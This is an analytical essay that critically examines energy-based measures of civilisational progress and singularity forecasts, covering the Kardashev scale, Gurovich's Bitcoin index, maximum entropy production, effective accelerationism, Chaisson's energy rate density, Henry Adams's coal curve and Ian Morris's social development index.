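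Their model puts world energy use at 928 to 940 exajoules in 2060, about 50% more than in 2020, which would raise K to only 0.7474. Since the forecast rises by similar amounts each year, its percentage growth falls and K flattens out, the opposite of what a singularity requires. They also modeled a scenario in which nuclear fusion arrives around 2060 and changes the world as much as the last industrial revolution did. K then reaches 0.77 by 2100, compared with 0.75 without fusion. Because K is logarithmic, that small gap is the difference between about 52 and 34 terawatts.

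In this model, the size of the economy was by far the best predictor of energy use, though Zhang and colleagues say the direction of causation is still disputed. They forecast energy use from economic growth, so their result can't show how more energy would affect the economy.

Some people treat the scale as a goal. Scientific American's *What is the Kardashev scale, and can we climb it?* describes the wish to become a Type II civilisation as a trend among "tech bros", and the rocket company SpaceX has also adopted the scale. A goal can motivate people to build power stations, but it isn't evidence that energy use will grow.

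### Waste counts as much as computation

Two civilisations that each use 20 terawatts have the same K, even if one wastes nearly all of it and the other runs excellent computers. Gurovich's central criticism of the scale is that power measures how much energy a civilisation uses, but not what the energy achieves.

The index can fall when technology improves. The world turns about a third of its energy supply into useful work. If engineers could eliminate all waste, the same heating, transport and industry would need only a third of the energy. K would drop from 0.73 to 0.68, almost back to its 1965 value of 0.67. White's formula handles this case better, since lower energy use and higher efficiency would cancel out and culture would stay level.

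This criticism applies to reading K as a measure of progress, but not to using it in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). Ćirković (2016) calls the scale perhaps the worthiest legacy of SETI's founders and presents it as a practical way to classify search targets by their effect on their physical environment. Waste doesn't matter for that purpose, because a wasteful civilisation and an efficient one that use the same power eventually give off about the same amount of heat, and a distant telescope could detect either.

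Sagan proposed a second measure, the amount of information a civilisation possesses. He labelled the levels with letters, starting with A for a million bits and multiplying by ten for each further letter, and placed the humanity of 1973 at H. Kardashev later listed stored information and the mass of a civilisation's constructions alongside power. The cosmologist John Barrow suggested ranking civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate, from everyday objects down through molecules and atoms to elementary particles. Vidal and colleagues doubt that a civilisation has to choose between expanding outwards and learning to manipulate smaller things, since experiments on particles need huge amounts of energy.

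These alternatives matter to the singularity debate because an intelligence explosion could show up on one and not on another. An explosion driven by software alone, for example, could leave K almost unchanged.

### Gurovich's test of the 1% forecast

Gurovich compared Kardashev's forecast with 60 annual figures for world energy use, from 4.95 terawatts in 1965 to 20.16 terawatts in 2024. Gurovich tested three curves: growth of exactly 1% a year, exponential growth at whatever rate fitted best, and a straight line.

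The 1% curve fits badly because energy use grew faster than that. At 1% a year, Kardashev's 1964 figure of 4 terawatts would have become about 7 terawatts by 2024, barely a third of the real figure. The lower end of the 3–4% projection that he mentioned and then set aside would have been closer, at about 24 terawatts. Gurovich's best-fitting rate is 2.01%. Compounding between the first and last years gives a higher rate, 2.4%, because energy use grew fastest in the early decades and a fitted curve follows the larger, later values more closely.

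The paper's subtitle, "statistical falsification of exponential energy growth", overstates the results, because the test rejects only one growth rate. An exponential at 2.01% and a straight line each account for 98.7% of the variation in the data, and Gurovich finds no statistically significant difference between them. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that observed growth is "sub-exponential", as Gurovich describes it. Other evidence does point to a slowdown, since growth averaged only 1.4% a year between 2015 and 2025, according to the Energy Institute.

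Gurovich is on firmer ground about how little the data say regarding the distant future:

| Curve fitted to 1965–2024 | Time to Sagan's Type I | Time to Type II |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 2.01% a year | About 310 years | About 1,500 years |
| Straight line, 0.244 terawatts a year | About 41,000 years | About 1.6 million billion years |

The last figure is more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. Linear growth therefore gives an absurd date, while exponential growth would produce enough waste heat to make the Earth uninhabitable long before civilisation reached Type II. Gurovich calls this problem "Kardashev's Conundrum" and concludes that civilisations rarely if ever reach Type II. This could explain why astronomers have not found any Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that capture all of a star's light.

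Sixty years of data from one planet are too little to justify extending a straight line for 41,000 years, let alone beyond the Sun's lifetime. A civilisation that moved its industry into space could also avoid most of the heat problem. Gurovich concedes that a future technological transition or expansion into space could restore exponential growth. He did not fit a hyperbola, so the paper provides no direct evidence about a finite-time singularity.

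To replace Kardashev's measure, Gurovich proposes dividing the world's power by the computing done on the Bitcoin network:

B = P / H

H is the number of hashes, or trial calculations, that computers around the world perform each second to secure Bitcoin. It rose from about 7 million in 2009 to 6.2 × 10²⁰ in 2024, when B was about 3 × 10⁻⁸ joules per hash. A lower B means a more advanced civilisation, and on this scale a Type II civilisation is one that approaches the minimum energy per hash that physics allows. Gurovich chose Bitcoin because its records are public, continuous and hard to forge.

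Measuring what energy accomplishes is reasonable, but B does this poorly. Its numerator includes all the energy people use for heating, transport and factories, so B isn't the energy used per hash. World power use grew by only about 30% over those years while hashing grew by a factor of nearly 10¹⁴, and Gurovich acknowledges that B is therefore almost entirely the inverse of the hash rate. If miners bought twice as many identical machines, B would nearly halve without any gain in efficiency, and if governments banned mining, civilisation would appear to collapse.

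Hashes are also an odd choice for Gurovich, who objects to counting waste as progress, since miners discard almost every hash they compute. Gurovich admits that the denominator is a modelling decision and that others, such as the world's total computing operations, would give different trajectories. Total operations would at least include the computing that AI depends on.

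## Thermodynamic arguments and the comparison of energy flows across nature

White and Kardashev both expected civilisations to use ever more energy, but neither derived that growth from physics. Other writers have tried to, arguing that systems that take in and use up energy faster than their rivals tend to prevail, whether they are bacteria, forests or economies. If these writers are right, rising energy use needs no cultural explanation, and the feedback behind an energy-based singularity is supported by something like a natural law.

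These arguments start from the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system never falls. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless for doing work. A living thing can stay ordered only by taking in energy that can still do work, called available or free energy, and giving off heat. But the second law does not determine how fast entropy rises. A tank of petrol would produce a lot of entropy if it burned, yet it can sit in a garage for years without violating the second law. The claim that nature favours *faster* energy use therefore needs a further argument.

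### Lotka's argument from natural selection

The American biophysicist Alfred Lotka found one in natural selection. Lotka (1922), in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, took up the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's remark that living things compete for available energy, and reasoned as follows:

1. Organisms that capture available energy and direct it into the survival of their species do better than those that do so less well.
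2. At first this only diverts energy from the losers to the winners.
3. If some energy is still going unused, any type of organism that can tap it will spread, and the total flow of energy through the living world will rise.
4. The same goes for organisms that turn unused matter into living matter, or that pass matter through the cycle of growth and decay more quickly.

Lotka's example of the last step was American farming, which then produced enough food for about 105 million people. If farmers could make crops grow twice as fast and harvest twice a year, the same land would feed twice as many people. Twice as much energy would flow through people and crops, although there would be no more plants in the fields at any one time. He thought humans had long been speeding up the circulation of matter in this way, perhaps "unconsciously fulfilling a law of nature".

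Lotka concluded that natural selection pushes the flow of energy through the living world towards the highest level that the constraints on it allow. But selection can act only on the types that variation produces, so he called it only probable that suitable types would appear. He also wrote that where energy is scarce, the most economical organism has the advantage. He admitted that nobody had yet worked out what the phrase about constraints meant.

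Some of Lotka's successors make stronger claims. Bettencourt, for example, writes in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* that the idea "must be true because it follows from the laws of physics". This seems too strong, because physics implies only that organisms need available energy. The claim that a larger supply leads to more offspring is biological, and it fails wherever something else, such as water or nesting sites, limits a species.

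The constraints clause also makes the principle hard to refute. A lizard uses less than a tenth as much energy per gram as a mouse, yet lizards have survived. Lotka could fairly answer that his maximum concerns the living world as a whole, and that lizards and mice together may use more energy than either would alone. But then the principle can't predict which species will win, let alone which society. It also has no growth rate. A system approaching a maximum set by its constraints may well slow down, whereas a singularity requires growth to accelerate.

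### Maximum power and maximum entropy production

This kind of reasoning led to two families of principles. In 1955 Howard Odum and the chemist R. C. Pinkerton proposed the *maximum power principle*, which holds that, under the right conditions, the systems that survive are those that deliver the most power. The *maximum entropy production principle* holds that a system driven by an outside source of energy, and free enough to rearrange itself, will settle into the steady state that produces entropy fastest. In 1989 Rod Swenson proposed a stronger version, the *law of maximum entropy production*, as a fourth law of thermodynamics. It holds that a system takes the available path that produces entropy fastest at every moment, not only in its final state.

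Power delivered and entropy produced are different quantities, and a simple electrical circuit shows how much they can differ. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin, 2026) uses a circuit with a voltage source V, a fixed resistor R and a device whose resistance r can change. The power released is V²r/(r + R)² in the device and V²/(r + R) in the whole circuit. All of this power becomes heat, so dividing the circuit's total power by the temperature of the surroundings gives the rate of entropy production. The table gives both powers as a share of V²/R, the most the circuit can release.

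| Device's resistance compared with the fixed resistor | Power in the device | Power in the whole circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as large | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 times as large | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| Equal | 25% | 50% |
| One-tenth | 8.3% | 91% |
| One-hundredth | 1.0% | 99% |

A device that maximised its own power would stop at the resistance in the middle row. If the whole circuit maximised entropy production, the device's resistance would keep falling and nearly all the heat would come from the fixed resistor. So the principle that "entropy production tends to a maximum" has no definite meaning unless we specify which system it applies to.

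The best-known success of the idea comes from climate science. In the 1970s Garth Paltridge assumed that the atmosphere moves heat in whatever way produces entropy fastest, and calculated temperatures that roughly matched the real ones. Later researchers did similar calculations for Mars and Saturn's moon Titan. Others have published counterexamples, which defenders of the principle say lie outside its scope. Han and colleagues concede that scientists have not generally accepted the principle, and they warn that a supporter can call any observed rate of entropy production the maximum that the constraints allow.

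### Silver particles and the path up the Kardashev scale

Han and colleagues chose a circuit because they could calculate the maximum in advance. They suspended microscopic silver wires or flakes in alcohol between two steel needles and applied a voltage. In many runs, the particles formed a chain connecting the needles, and the resistance fell sharply within about a millisecond. Across 21 runs in which flakes formed a chain, the final current averaged 96.6% of the most the circuit allowed.

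They then connected two identical vials side by side. In 14 of 15 runs, one vial took almost all the current. At the highest voltage, 300 volts, both formed chains and split the current 54 to 44. In one run, the vial carrying more current switched several times as chains broke and reformed. Han and colleagues see this as natural selection without life, in which the structure that dissipates energy fastest deprives its competitors of energy.

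The results are real, but explaining them requires no new law. Once a highly conductive chain bridges the needles, Ohm's law alone brings the current close to its maximum. The two vials share the same voltage, so the first chain to form removes the voltage that the other vial needs. In other runs no chain formed because the particles sank first, and the 96.6% average excludes those runs. A convincing test would use a case where the proposed law and ordinary circuit theory predict different outcomes.

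The paper then applies the result to civilisations. Early animals released energy mainly inside their own bodies, whereas humans now release most of it in power stations, factories and data centres, much as the heat in the experiment moved from the silver chain to the resistor. Han and colleagues conclude from this that climbing the Kardashev scale is "not optional or cultural" but the thermodynamic path of any long-lived technological civilisation. If humanity survives, they say, it will "inevitably" reach Type I in 200 to 500 years and Type II 3,000 to 10,000 years after that.

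Their graph gives different dates from their text. It fits an exponential with growth of about 1.5% a year to two centuries of energy data, and the fitted curve reaches Type I around 2600, Type II around 4100 and Type III around 5600. The first date is later than the 500 years given in the text, and the gap between the first two is only half the shortest one the text allows. The dates also depend on the growth rate of the past two hundred years, which the proposed law does not predict. The curve is exponential, so it has no singularity.

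The physics is also a problem, because a law favouring entropy production cannot be what drives a planet towards Type I if a civilisation produces barely more entropy than a plain of black asphalt. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that the Earth turns sunlight into heat whether or not anything lives on it. Mercury, which is lifeless, receives roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth does. All the power that humanity uses is about one part in 8,500 of the sunlight reaching the Earth. A civilisation that ran on solar panels would hardly change the planet's entropy production. Burning coal or splitting uranium does add to it, and so would catching sunlight that now escapes into space.

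### Effective accelerationism

Some people have drawn practical advice from these ideas. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement whose founders posted under the names Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) identifies the first of them as Guillaume Verdon, co-founder of the company Extropic, and quotes his slogan about building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". The movement's reasoning appears at more length in a set of point-form notes, which Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published that July. It runs roughly as follows:

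1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more of it. This is "dissipative adaptation", an idea of the physicist Jeremy England.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.
3. Life, evolution and intelligence are instances of this process. So are companies and states, which compete for resources, and capitalism is itself a form of intelligence that directs resources to where they are useful.
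4. Free competition finds new uses for energy better than central control does, because planners cannot model so complex a system and suppress the variety it needs to adapt.
5. People should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up towards its limit, the "technocapital singularity".

England's work supports the first step only under certain conditions. His equation compares the chances that a driven system will end up in one state or another. Its four terms are how much energy the system dissipates on the way, how close each state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the system can get there, and how consistent the dissipation is across the possible routes. More dissipation makes a state more likely only if the other three terms are equal. The LessWrong essay accepts England's mathematics but argues that the other terms contain all the difficult chemistry, so nobody can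 use the equation to predict whether a given planet will produce life. It also notes that the equation requires an outside source of energy, and the universe as a whole has no known one. The second step, about the universe, goes beyond what England derived.

The third and fourth steps are analogies and economic claims. They may be right, but physics doesn't establish them. The notes cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to how much fitness varies within it. Fisher's process works because unsuccessful variants die out while the rest carry on, but humanity has only one civilisation to experiment on.

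The text also switches between two goals. Step 2 has matter converting free energy into entropy, while the passage on the "will of the universe" has civilisations converting it into "utility". A forest fire converts a lot of free energy into entropy but produces nothing useful. In a later debate between Verdon and the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy, according to *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*, Leahy got as far as establishing that e/acc "isn't about maximizing entropy". That is a sensible position, but usefulness is not a quantity in thermodynamics, so the physical argument no longer supports the goal.

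Even if every physical step were sound, the advice would not follow, because nature's tendency towards something does not make it good or give anyone a reason to help it along. The LessWrong essay observes that nature also had a "penchant for infant death", which people have felt free to resist. It adds that people cannot choose whether to obey a real law, such as gravity when they are thrown out of an aeroplane, so if they can slow growth down, the tendency cannot be that strong.

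One reply from the founders and their supporters is that resistance fails. Beff Jezos and bayeslord write that higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored", and that trying to keep civilisation as it is would be "a recipe for catastrophic failure". A critic in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *what are some good critiques of e acc* reports encountering a blunter version, that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. This is a prediction, not a moral argument. Acceleration will happen without a movement to promote it if the prediction is true, and if it is false, people have a choice and still need a reason to choose growth.

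In the debate with Leahy, Verdon argued that people like friendship because evolution hard-coded it into them. On this view, human values come from the same process that critics want to judge by those values. The viewer who recorded the exchange did not think this confused "is" with "ought". The argument explains where values come from, but not which of them to act on. Evolution also favoured leaving as many descendants as possible, yet few people who use contraception think they are making an ethical mistake. According to *on the debate between jezos and leahy*, Verdon briefly conceded that free energy and growth are not his only ultimate values. Once other values count, people have to weigh them against growth, and thermodynamics does not determine how.

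A better argument in the notes is that intelligent life is a rare and valuable state of matter, most free energy lies beyond the solar system, and preserving intelligent life in the long run will require collecting that energy. This argument starts from an explicit value instead of trying to derive one from physics. It does not clearly support haste, though, since a civilisation that hopes to last for billions of years loses little by taking a few extra decades to avoid destroying itself.

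### Chaisson's energy rate density

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson approached the subject from the other end, by measuring energy flows across nature before theorising about them. Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, looked for one number that could compare the complexity of a star, an animal and a machine. Total energy won't do, because a star handles far more of it than an amoeba and is much simpler. He chose *energy rate density*, the energy that passes through a system per second for each gram of its mass:

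energy rate density = power / mass

Energy rate density is measured in ergs per second per gram (erg/s/g), and 10,000 erg/s/g equals one watt per kilogram. The Sun gives off 4 × 10³³ ergs a second and has a mass of 2 × 10³³ grams, so its energy rate density is 2 erg/s/g. A 70-kilogram adult who eats 2,700 kilocalories a day runs on about 130 watts. That is nearly 2 watts per kilogram, or 2 × 10⁴ erg/s/g, about ten thousand times the Sun's figure.

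| System | Energy rate density (erg/s/g) |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.1 |
| Sun | 2 |
| Plants | about 10⁴ |
| Human body | 2 × 10⁴ |
| Human brain | 1.5 × 10⁵ |
| Laptop | 2.8 × 10⁵ |
| Human society as a whole | 5 × 10⁵ |
| Car | about 10⁶ |
| Jet aircraft | 2 × 10⁷ to 8 × 10⁷ |

The values rise over nearly 14 billion years when systems are ordered by when each kind first appeared, slowly for galaxies and stars, faster for living things and fastest for human culture. Chaisson identifies this rise with the acceleration that people vaguely sense when they say that "something" is speeding up. In the last part of the curve, the values for machines are rising faster than those for people, and some already exceed that of the human brain. He takes this as evidence that a technological singularity is "indeed near".

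He uses "singularity", however, to mean a major milestone in evolution, without implying that any quantity becomes infinite. He counts many earlier ones, including the first stars, the origin of life, the first multicellular organisms and the birth of language. Humans merging with machines, or being replaced by them, would be another, and probably not the last. He also notes that earlier milestones often ended in coexistence, as when plants and animals adapted to each other's benefit. He says his data are too rough to show whether machines will dominate people, merge with them or live alongside them. He nonetheless holds that humanity "should not and could not" halt the growth of machines, given the natural rise of the curve. Like the e/acc argument, this doesn't justify the step from what happens in nature to what people should do.

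The claim of faster-than-exponential growth rests on a graph with logarithmic scales for both time and energy rate density. A straight line on such a graph represents a power law, though Chaisson reads the straight lines on his as exponential growth. If the time axis counts years before the present, as the spacing of his figures suggests, the power law reaches infinity on the date the graph was drawn. Drawing the graph a century later would move the infinity to that later date.

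Energy rate density gives some strange rankings as a measure of complexity. A jet scores more than a hundred times higher than a human brain, and by Chaisson's figures cycling is four times as complex as playing the violin. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose reply follows the chapter, calls it the best attempt to quantify complexity that he has seen, but doubts that anyone will accept that a jet engine is a thousand times more complex than a mammal. Chaisson's defence is that the number measures complexity, not intelligence, and that flying in three dimensions is demanding for birds as well as aircraft, but this works only if one already accepts the measure.

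The result also depends on which mass is counted. For society, Chaisson divides the world's 18 terawatts by the mass of human bodies and leaves out buildings, roads and machines, although most of the energy goes to them. His figure is in effect White's energy per person divided by body weight. If each person's share of buildings and equipment weighs 100 tonnes, including it would cut society's value from 5 × 10⁵ to about 260, far below a plant's and only about twice that of an ageing red giant star. For aircraft, he does count the mass of the machine, sometimes using only the engine and sometimes the whole plane.

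Some of the machine figures are also doubtful. The chapter gives a Boeing 747 a value of 2.7 × 10⁷, but the power and mass it lists, 110 megawatts and 180 tonnes, yield 6 × 10⁶. The two roughly agree only if 110 megawatts is the power of one of the four engines. The "typical" car burns a million kilocalories of petrol a day, which is about 130 litres. The machine values also apply only while the machine is running (a parked car has a value of zero), whereas the human value is an average over day and night.

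Computers are the most telling case for the singularity debate. Chaisson gives the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s an energy rate density of 3.2 × 10⁵ and a laptop of around 2010 one of 2.8 × 10⁵, while noting that the laptop nearly matches early supercomputers in speed. One cabinet of the Cray used about 22 kilowatts and the laptop 60 watts. On this measure, computers became slightly less complex over three decades in which engineers cut the power needed for the same work more than 300-fold. Chaisson suggests that rising energy rate density may underlie Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But at his rate of one doubling every 18 months, that number would have grown a millionfold over the same three decades, while energy rate density fell slightly.

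Chaisson finds a trend towards higher energy throughput, but he states that his data show no maximum energy principle, minimum entropy state or maximum entropy production. His work is still sometimes grouped with the maximum principles, as in the 2025 essay *Towards Pragmatist Thermodynamics*, which lists it among studies that find the trend. He thinks the data suggest that each kind of system has a best range of energy flow and fails outside it. A brain dies without fuel, for example, and a body would burn up if it used energy at the rate of a whole society. This counts against using his curve to argue that more energy is always better.

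The curve also does not have to keep rising. Chaisson says that many systems follow an S-shape, growing quickly and then levelling off, and that the overall rise is the sum of many such curves. The engines he cites fit this pattern. Their energy rate density rose nearly 190-fold between Nikolaus Otto's engine of 1878 and the Liberty aircraft engines of the First World War, but only by another third between those and the first jet engines of the Second. Modis concludes that society's curve is already past its midpoint and that growth in complexity will soon slow. Chaisson had already argued that slower growth is still growth, and that systems which survive show no noticeable decline.

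He puts today's "technologists", the people of the most developed countries, at the top of the social curve with 2 × 10⁶. But energy supply per person in the United States has fallen since 2015, and energy rate density must have fallen with it unless average body mass also fell.

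## Energy use as a historical measure of progress

Chaisson's curve covers the whole industrial age with only its last few points. Historians who want to know whether human progress is accelerating need a finer measure, and Henry Adams chose coal. He explained his method in *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his memoir dated 1904 and reproduced by Standard Ebooks. He gave no argument that coal was the right measure, remarking only that nineteenth-century society had "by common accord" measured its progress that way.

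### Henry Adams and the coal curve

Adams estimated that the useful power from the world's coal output doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. He also estimated that a ton of coal gave three to four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840, which implies that tonnage rose only 16 to 21 times, doubling every 14 or 15 years. His measure therefore combines energy with efficiency, as White's formula later did, but for the whole world instead of per person.

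Adams tested the ten-year doubling period on ocean steamers. In 1905 anyone could buy a passage on a ship of 30,000 horsepower. Halving that figure for each decade back to 1835 gives 234 horsepower, which he called "accuracy enough for his purposes". But he gave no figure for any actual ship of 1835, so his readers have to take the agreement on trust. Such a figure could have made this a good test, because the result depends heavily on the doubling period. A period of 12 years would give 526 horsepower for 1835, and 8 years would give 70.

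Doubling every ten years means growth of 7.2% a year, which is fast but still exponential. Adams's scheme outpaces an exponential only because its doubling time was longer in earlier centuries, and he had no statistics from before 1820. He suggested that power might have doubled every 25 or 50 years in the eighteenth century, and said the choice of period mattered little until people admitted the acceleration itself. But the acceleration consists of the shortening of the doubling time, and he had guessed the earlier doubling times.

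Adams projected the nineteenth century's rate forward and expected every American alive in 2000 to control "unlimited power" and to think in ways unimaginable to earlier minds. To keep up, he wrote, the human mind "would need to jump". At that rate, the world's useful power would have doubled ten more times after 1900, a 1,024-fold increase. By Smil's estimate, useful energy actually grew at least 25-fold, or a little over 3% a year. Adams's projection was about 40 times too high.

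Adams erred partly because he mistook a new way of moving energy for a new source of it. After seeing the dynamos at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, he thought that "infinite costless energy" might arrive within a generation. The political economist Helen Thompson, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?*, notes that the physicist Samuel Langley had explained to Adams that a dynamo only carries the heat of coal elsewhere. Adams also overlooked oil, which was about to replace coal in the world's navies.

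### The Rule of Phase

In "The Rule of Phase applied to History", an essay dated 1 January 1909, Adams replaced his constant rate with one that rises. His brother Brooks published the essay posthumously in Adams's *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). The essay's title alludes to the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs's work on how substances pass between states such as ice, water and steam. Adams believed that human thought also changes state abruptly, and that it had done so around 1600, when Galileo, Bacon and Descartes turned it from religion to mechanics.

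He looked for a physical law that governed these changes and first compared thought to a comet falling towards the Sun. But society's power had grown a thousandfold in the nineteenth century, and no comet speeds up that much. He then borrowed a "law of squares" from electricity, under which the average motion of each phase is the square of the one before. If the religious age has a value of 36, the mechanical age has 36² = 1,296 and the next has nearly 1.7 million, which his graph shows as the "straight line to infinity".

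The durations follow the rule in reverse, so each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous phase's length. Adams calculated the dates for a mechanical age of 300 years, then asked what would happen if it lasted 100 years longer.

| Phase | Mechanical age of 300 years | Mechanical age of 400 years |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 years, to 1600 | 160,000 years, to 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 years, to 1900 | 400 years, to 2000 |
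| Electric | about 17 years, to 1917 | 20 years, to 2020 |
| Ethereal | about 4 years, to 1921 | about 4½ years, to 2025 |

Adams predicted that thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" at the end of the Ethereal Phase, in 1921. This did not happen, and by then physicists were abandoning the ether, the invisible substance after which he had named the phase. He offered the better-known date of 2025 only to show that another century made little difference. Elsewhere in the essay he suggested that the mechanical age might have ended in about 1870, when the dynamo came into use, in which case his rule would put the end of the series in 1890, nearly two decades before he wrote.

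He also did not predict thinking machines. He thought the limit might bring either a long stationary period, in which the current of thought would stop flowing, or human control of "cosmic forces". Because these outcomes are so different, a coincidence of dates means very little.

The rule also has a mathematical flaw, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60 months, or five years instead of 17. The same history gives quite different forecasts:

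| Unit of time | Electric Phase ends | Ethereal Phase ends |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 1905 | 1905 |
| Years | 1917 | 1921 |
| Decades | 1955 | 1978 |
| Centuries | 2073 | 2205 |

Even with time measured in years, Adams's rule doesn't lead to a singularity. Phases of about 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years would follow the four-year Ethereal Phase, but repeated square roots approach one and never fall below it, so the phases would go on forever, each lasting more than a year. Adams stopped after the Ethereal Phase because he took it to be the limit of thought, but nothing in his formula requires stopping there.

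It is uncertain how seriously Henry Adams meant all this. Brooks Adams wrote that Henry "dearly loved paradox" but was "intensely serious" about his philosophy. Burich, in *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History*, recounts that William Jordy's 1952 study, long the standard one, attributed Adams's scientific history to distortion and ignorance of physics. Burich thinks that Adams had read widely and may have meant his physics partly as a riddle for his colleagues. In 1910 Adams argued the opposite of his earlier view, that civilisation was running down as its energy dissipated. He had drawn both unlimited power and terminal decline from physics within six years, so he was not deriving either from data.

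### Ian Morris's index of social development

The historian Ian Morris has given the idea a much stronger basis. His *Social Development* (2010), a technical companion to his book *Why the West Rules—For Now*, scores the most developed regions of the West and the East from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE on four traits: energy capture per person, organisation (measured by the size of the largest city), capacity for war, and information technology. The society that ranked highest on a trait in 2000 got 250 points for it, and Morris scored all others in proportion.

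Morris took the energy figure for 2000 from modern statistics, but he had to estimate the earlier ones. He started with a chart that the geoscientist Earl Cook published in *Scientific American* in 1971. It gave typical figures for six kinds of society without sources, and he used it only for orders of magnitude. He then worked backwards from the best-known period, combining fuel and population data for 1900 and 1800. From there he skipped back to Roman times and the Ice Age, using estimates of Roman living standards and archaeological evidence about foragers. He filled the gaps with evidence about crops, tools and trade, and with cross-checks such as traces of ancient pollution in ice cores and peat bogs.

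Morris's figures cover food, animal feed, fuel and raw materials. For the Western core in 1800, he estimates 38,000 kilocalories per person per day, with 7,000 from fossil fuels, 6,000 from food and feed, and 25,000 from wood and other plant matter.

| Date (Western core) | Kilocalories per person per day | Kilowatts per person | Total score | Energy's share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4,000 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 100% |
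| 1 CE | 31,000 | 1.5 | 43.3 | 78% |
| 1000 CE | 26,000 | 1.3 | 30.3 | 94% |
| 1800 | 38,000 | 1.8 | 50.6 | 82% |
| 1900 | 92,000 | 4.5 | 170.2 | 59% |
| 2000 | 230,000 | 11.1 | 906.4 | 28% |

Energy accounts for a quarter of the index's available points but most of the points the West scored up to 1900, because the index measures everything against the year 2000. Roman literacy and record-keeping, for example, earn only 0.04 points because they are compared with modern computers. Up to 1800, the index is therefore mostly a graph of energy use, and anyone who cites it to show that progress and energy rose together is largely comparing energy with itself.

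Morris considered dropping the three traits other than energy and found that the graph would keep much the same shape. He kept them because energy alone would have distorted the picture of the twentieth century. By his summary, energy capture per person "merely doubled", while war-making capacity rose fifty-fold and information technology eighty-fold. Those two traits account for two-thirds of the points the West gained between 1900 and 2000, and energy for only a fifth.

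The energy figures don't follow the curve a singularity would require either. Western energy capture peaked under Rome at 31,000 kilocalories, fell to 25,000 by 700 CE and did not pass the Roman peak until about 1700, a setback much like the plateau in White's stages. The growth rate jumped with industrialisation but then barely changed, from 0.89% a year in the nineteenth century to 0.92% in the twentieth.

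The margins of error are too wide to exclude some acceleration. Morris thinks his scores are probably within 10% of the truth and certainly within 20%. He set those limits by asking how large the errors could be before the results became absurd. If he had scored the West 20% too low and the East 20% too high, for instance, Rome at its height would have been within five points of industrial Japan in 1900. The limits therefore rest on a historian's judgement of what is plausible rather than a statistical calculation. If his figure for 1800 were 10% too low and his figure for 1900 were 10% too high, growth would have accelerated mildly, from 0.7% a year in the nineteenth century to 1.0% in the twentieth.

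In his tables, Western energy capture rose by less than a fifth between 1500 and 1700, from 27,000 to 32,000 kilocalories. The score for war nearly tripled, as did the score for information technology, which at that date mainly reflects literacy and numeracy. Literacy, numeracy and gunnery were therefore improving quickly before coal transformed the energy supply. The scores are tiny and the estimates behind them are rough, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that growth in energy use always comes first.

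### Singularity or Nightfall

Morris ended *Why the West Rules—For Now* by extending his curves. If the scores keep rising at their twentieth-century pace, East and West will both reach about 5,000 points in 2103, more than five times the West's score in 2000. He argued that gains on that scale would change what human beings are, and called this the "Singularity", a word he borrowed from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He pictured the century as a race between the Singularity and a collapse from which a world with nuclear weapons might not recover, which he called "Nightfall" after a story by Isaac Asimov.

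In The Daily Beast's *Ian Morris's Big Idea* (2013), he said that the same five forces accompanied each of the several collapses in his history: mass migration, epidemics, state failure, famine and climate change. He did not expect the world to run out of fuel, but he feared that burning it, which had raised the scores, would change the climate, drive tens of millions of hungry people across borders and end in nuclear war.

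Morris reached the figure of 5,000 by extrapolating the total score. If each trait instead repeated its own twentieth-century growth, the West would have about 33,000 points by 2100. Information technology would supply 19,600 of them and war 12,500, while energy would supply about 620, or 2%. Because the same data can produce either total, the projection is a weak forecast. In 2010 Morris saw "good reason" to expect at least 5,000 points by 2100, but in the 2013 interview he called the prediction for 2103 "highly unlikely" and treated it as a way of testing assumptions.

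### Hall's "Henry Adams curve"

Cook's chart put Americans at 230,000 kilocalories a day in about 1970, the same figure that Morris gives for 2000. All the twentieth-century growth in that series therefore came in the first seventy years. The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall made this break a central theme of his book *Where Is My Flying Car?*

In *From Where is my Flying Car, chapter 3* (2021), Hall extends Adams's steady doubling back three centuries to the first steam engines and calls it the "Henry Adams curve". He says usable energy grew by about 7% a year, which he splits into 3% for population, 2% for efficiency and 2% for energy use per person. Compounded, these rates give almost exactly Adams's ten-year doubling.

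The 7% annual growth rate can't describe all the energy people used over that period. The world used 4.95 terawatts in 1965. At 7% annual growth, it would have used only about 180 kilowatts in 1712, when Thomas Newcomen built his first steam engine. That is roughly the output of two dozen of the largest waterwheels of the time, and England had thousands of water mills six centuries earlier. The rate makes more sense for steam engines alone, but any new technology grows quickly when it starts from a single machine.

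The 2% growth rate for energy use per person depends on leaving out wood. Hall omits it from the early American record because people burned it for heat, while food powered the muscles that did the work. The omission is defensible, but it makes growth look faster because coal partly replaced wood. In Morris's figures for the Western core, fossil energy per person grew by 1.8% a year in the nineteenth century, while total energy per person grew by only 0.9%.

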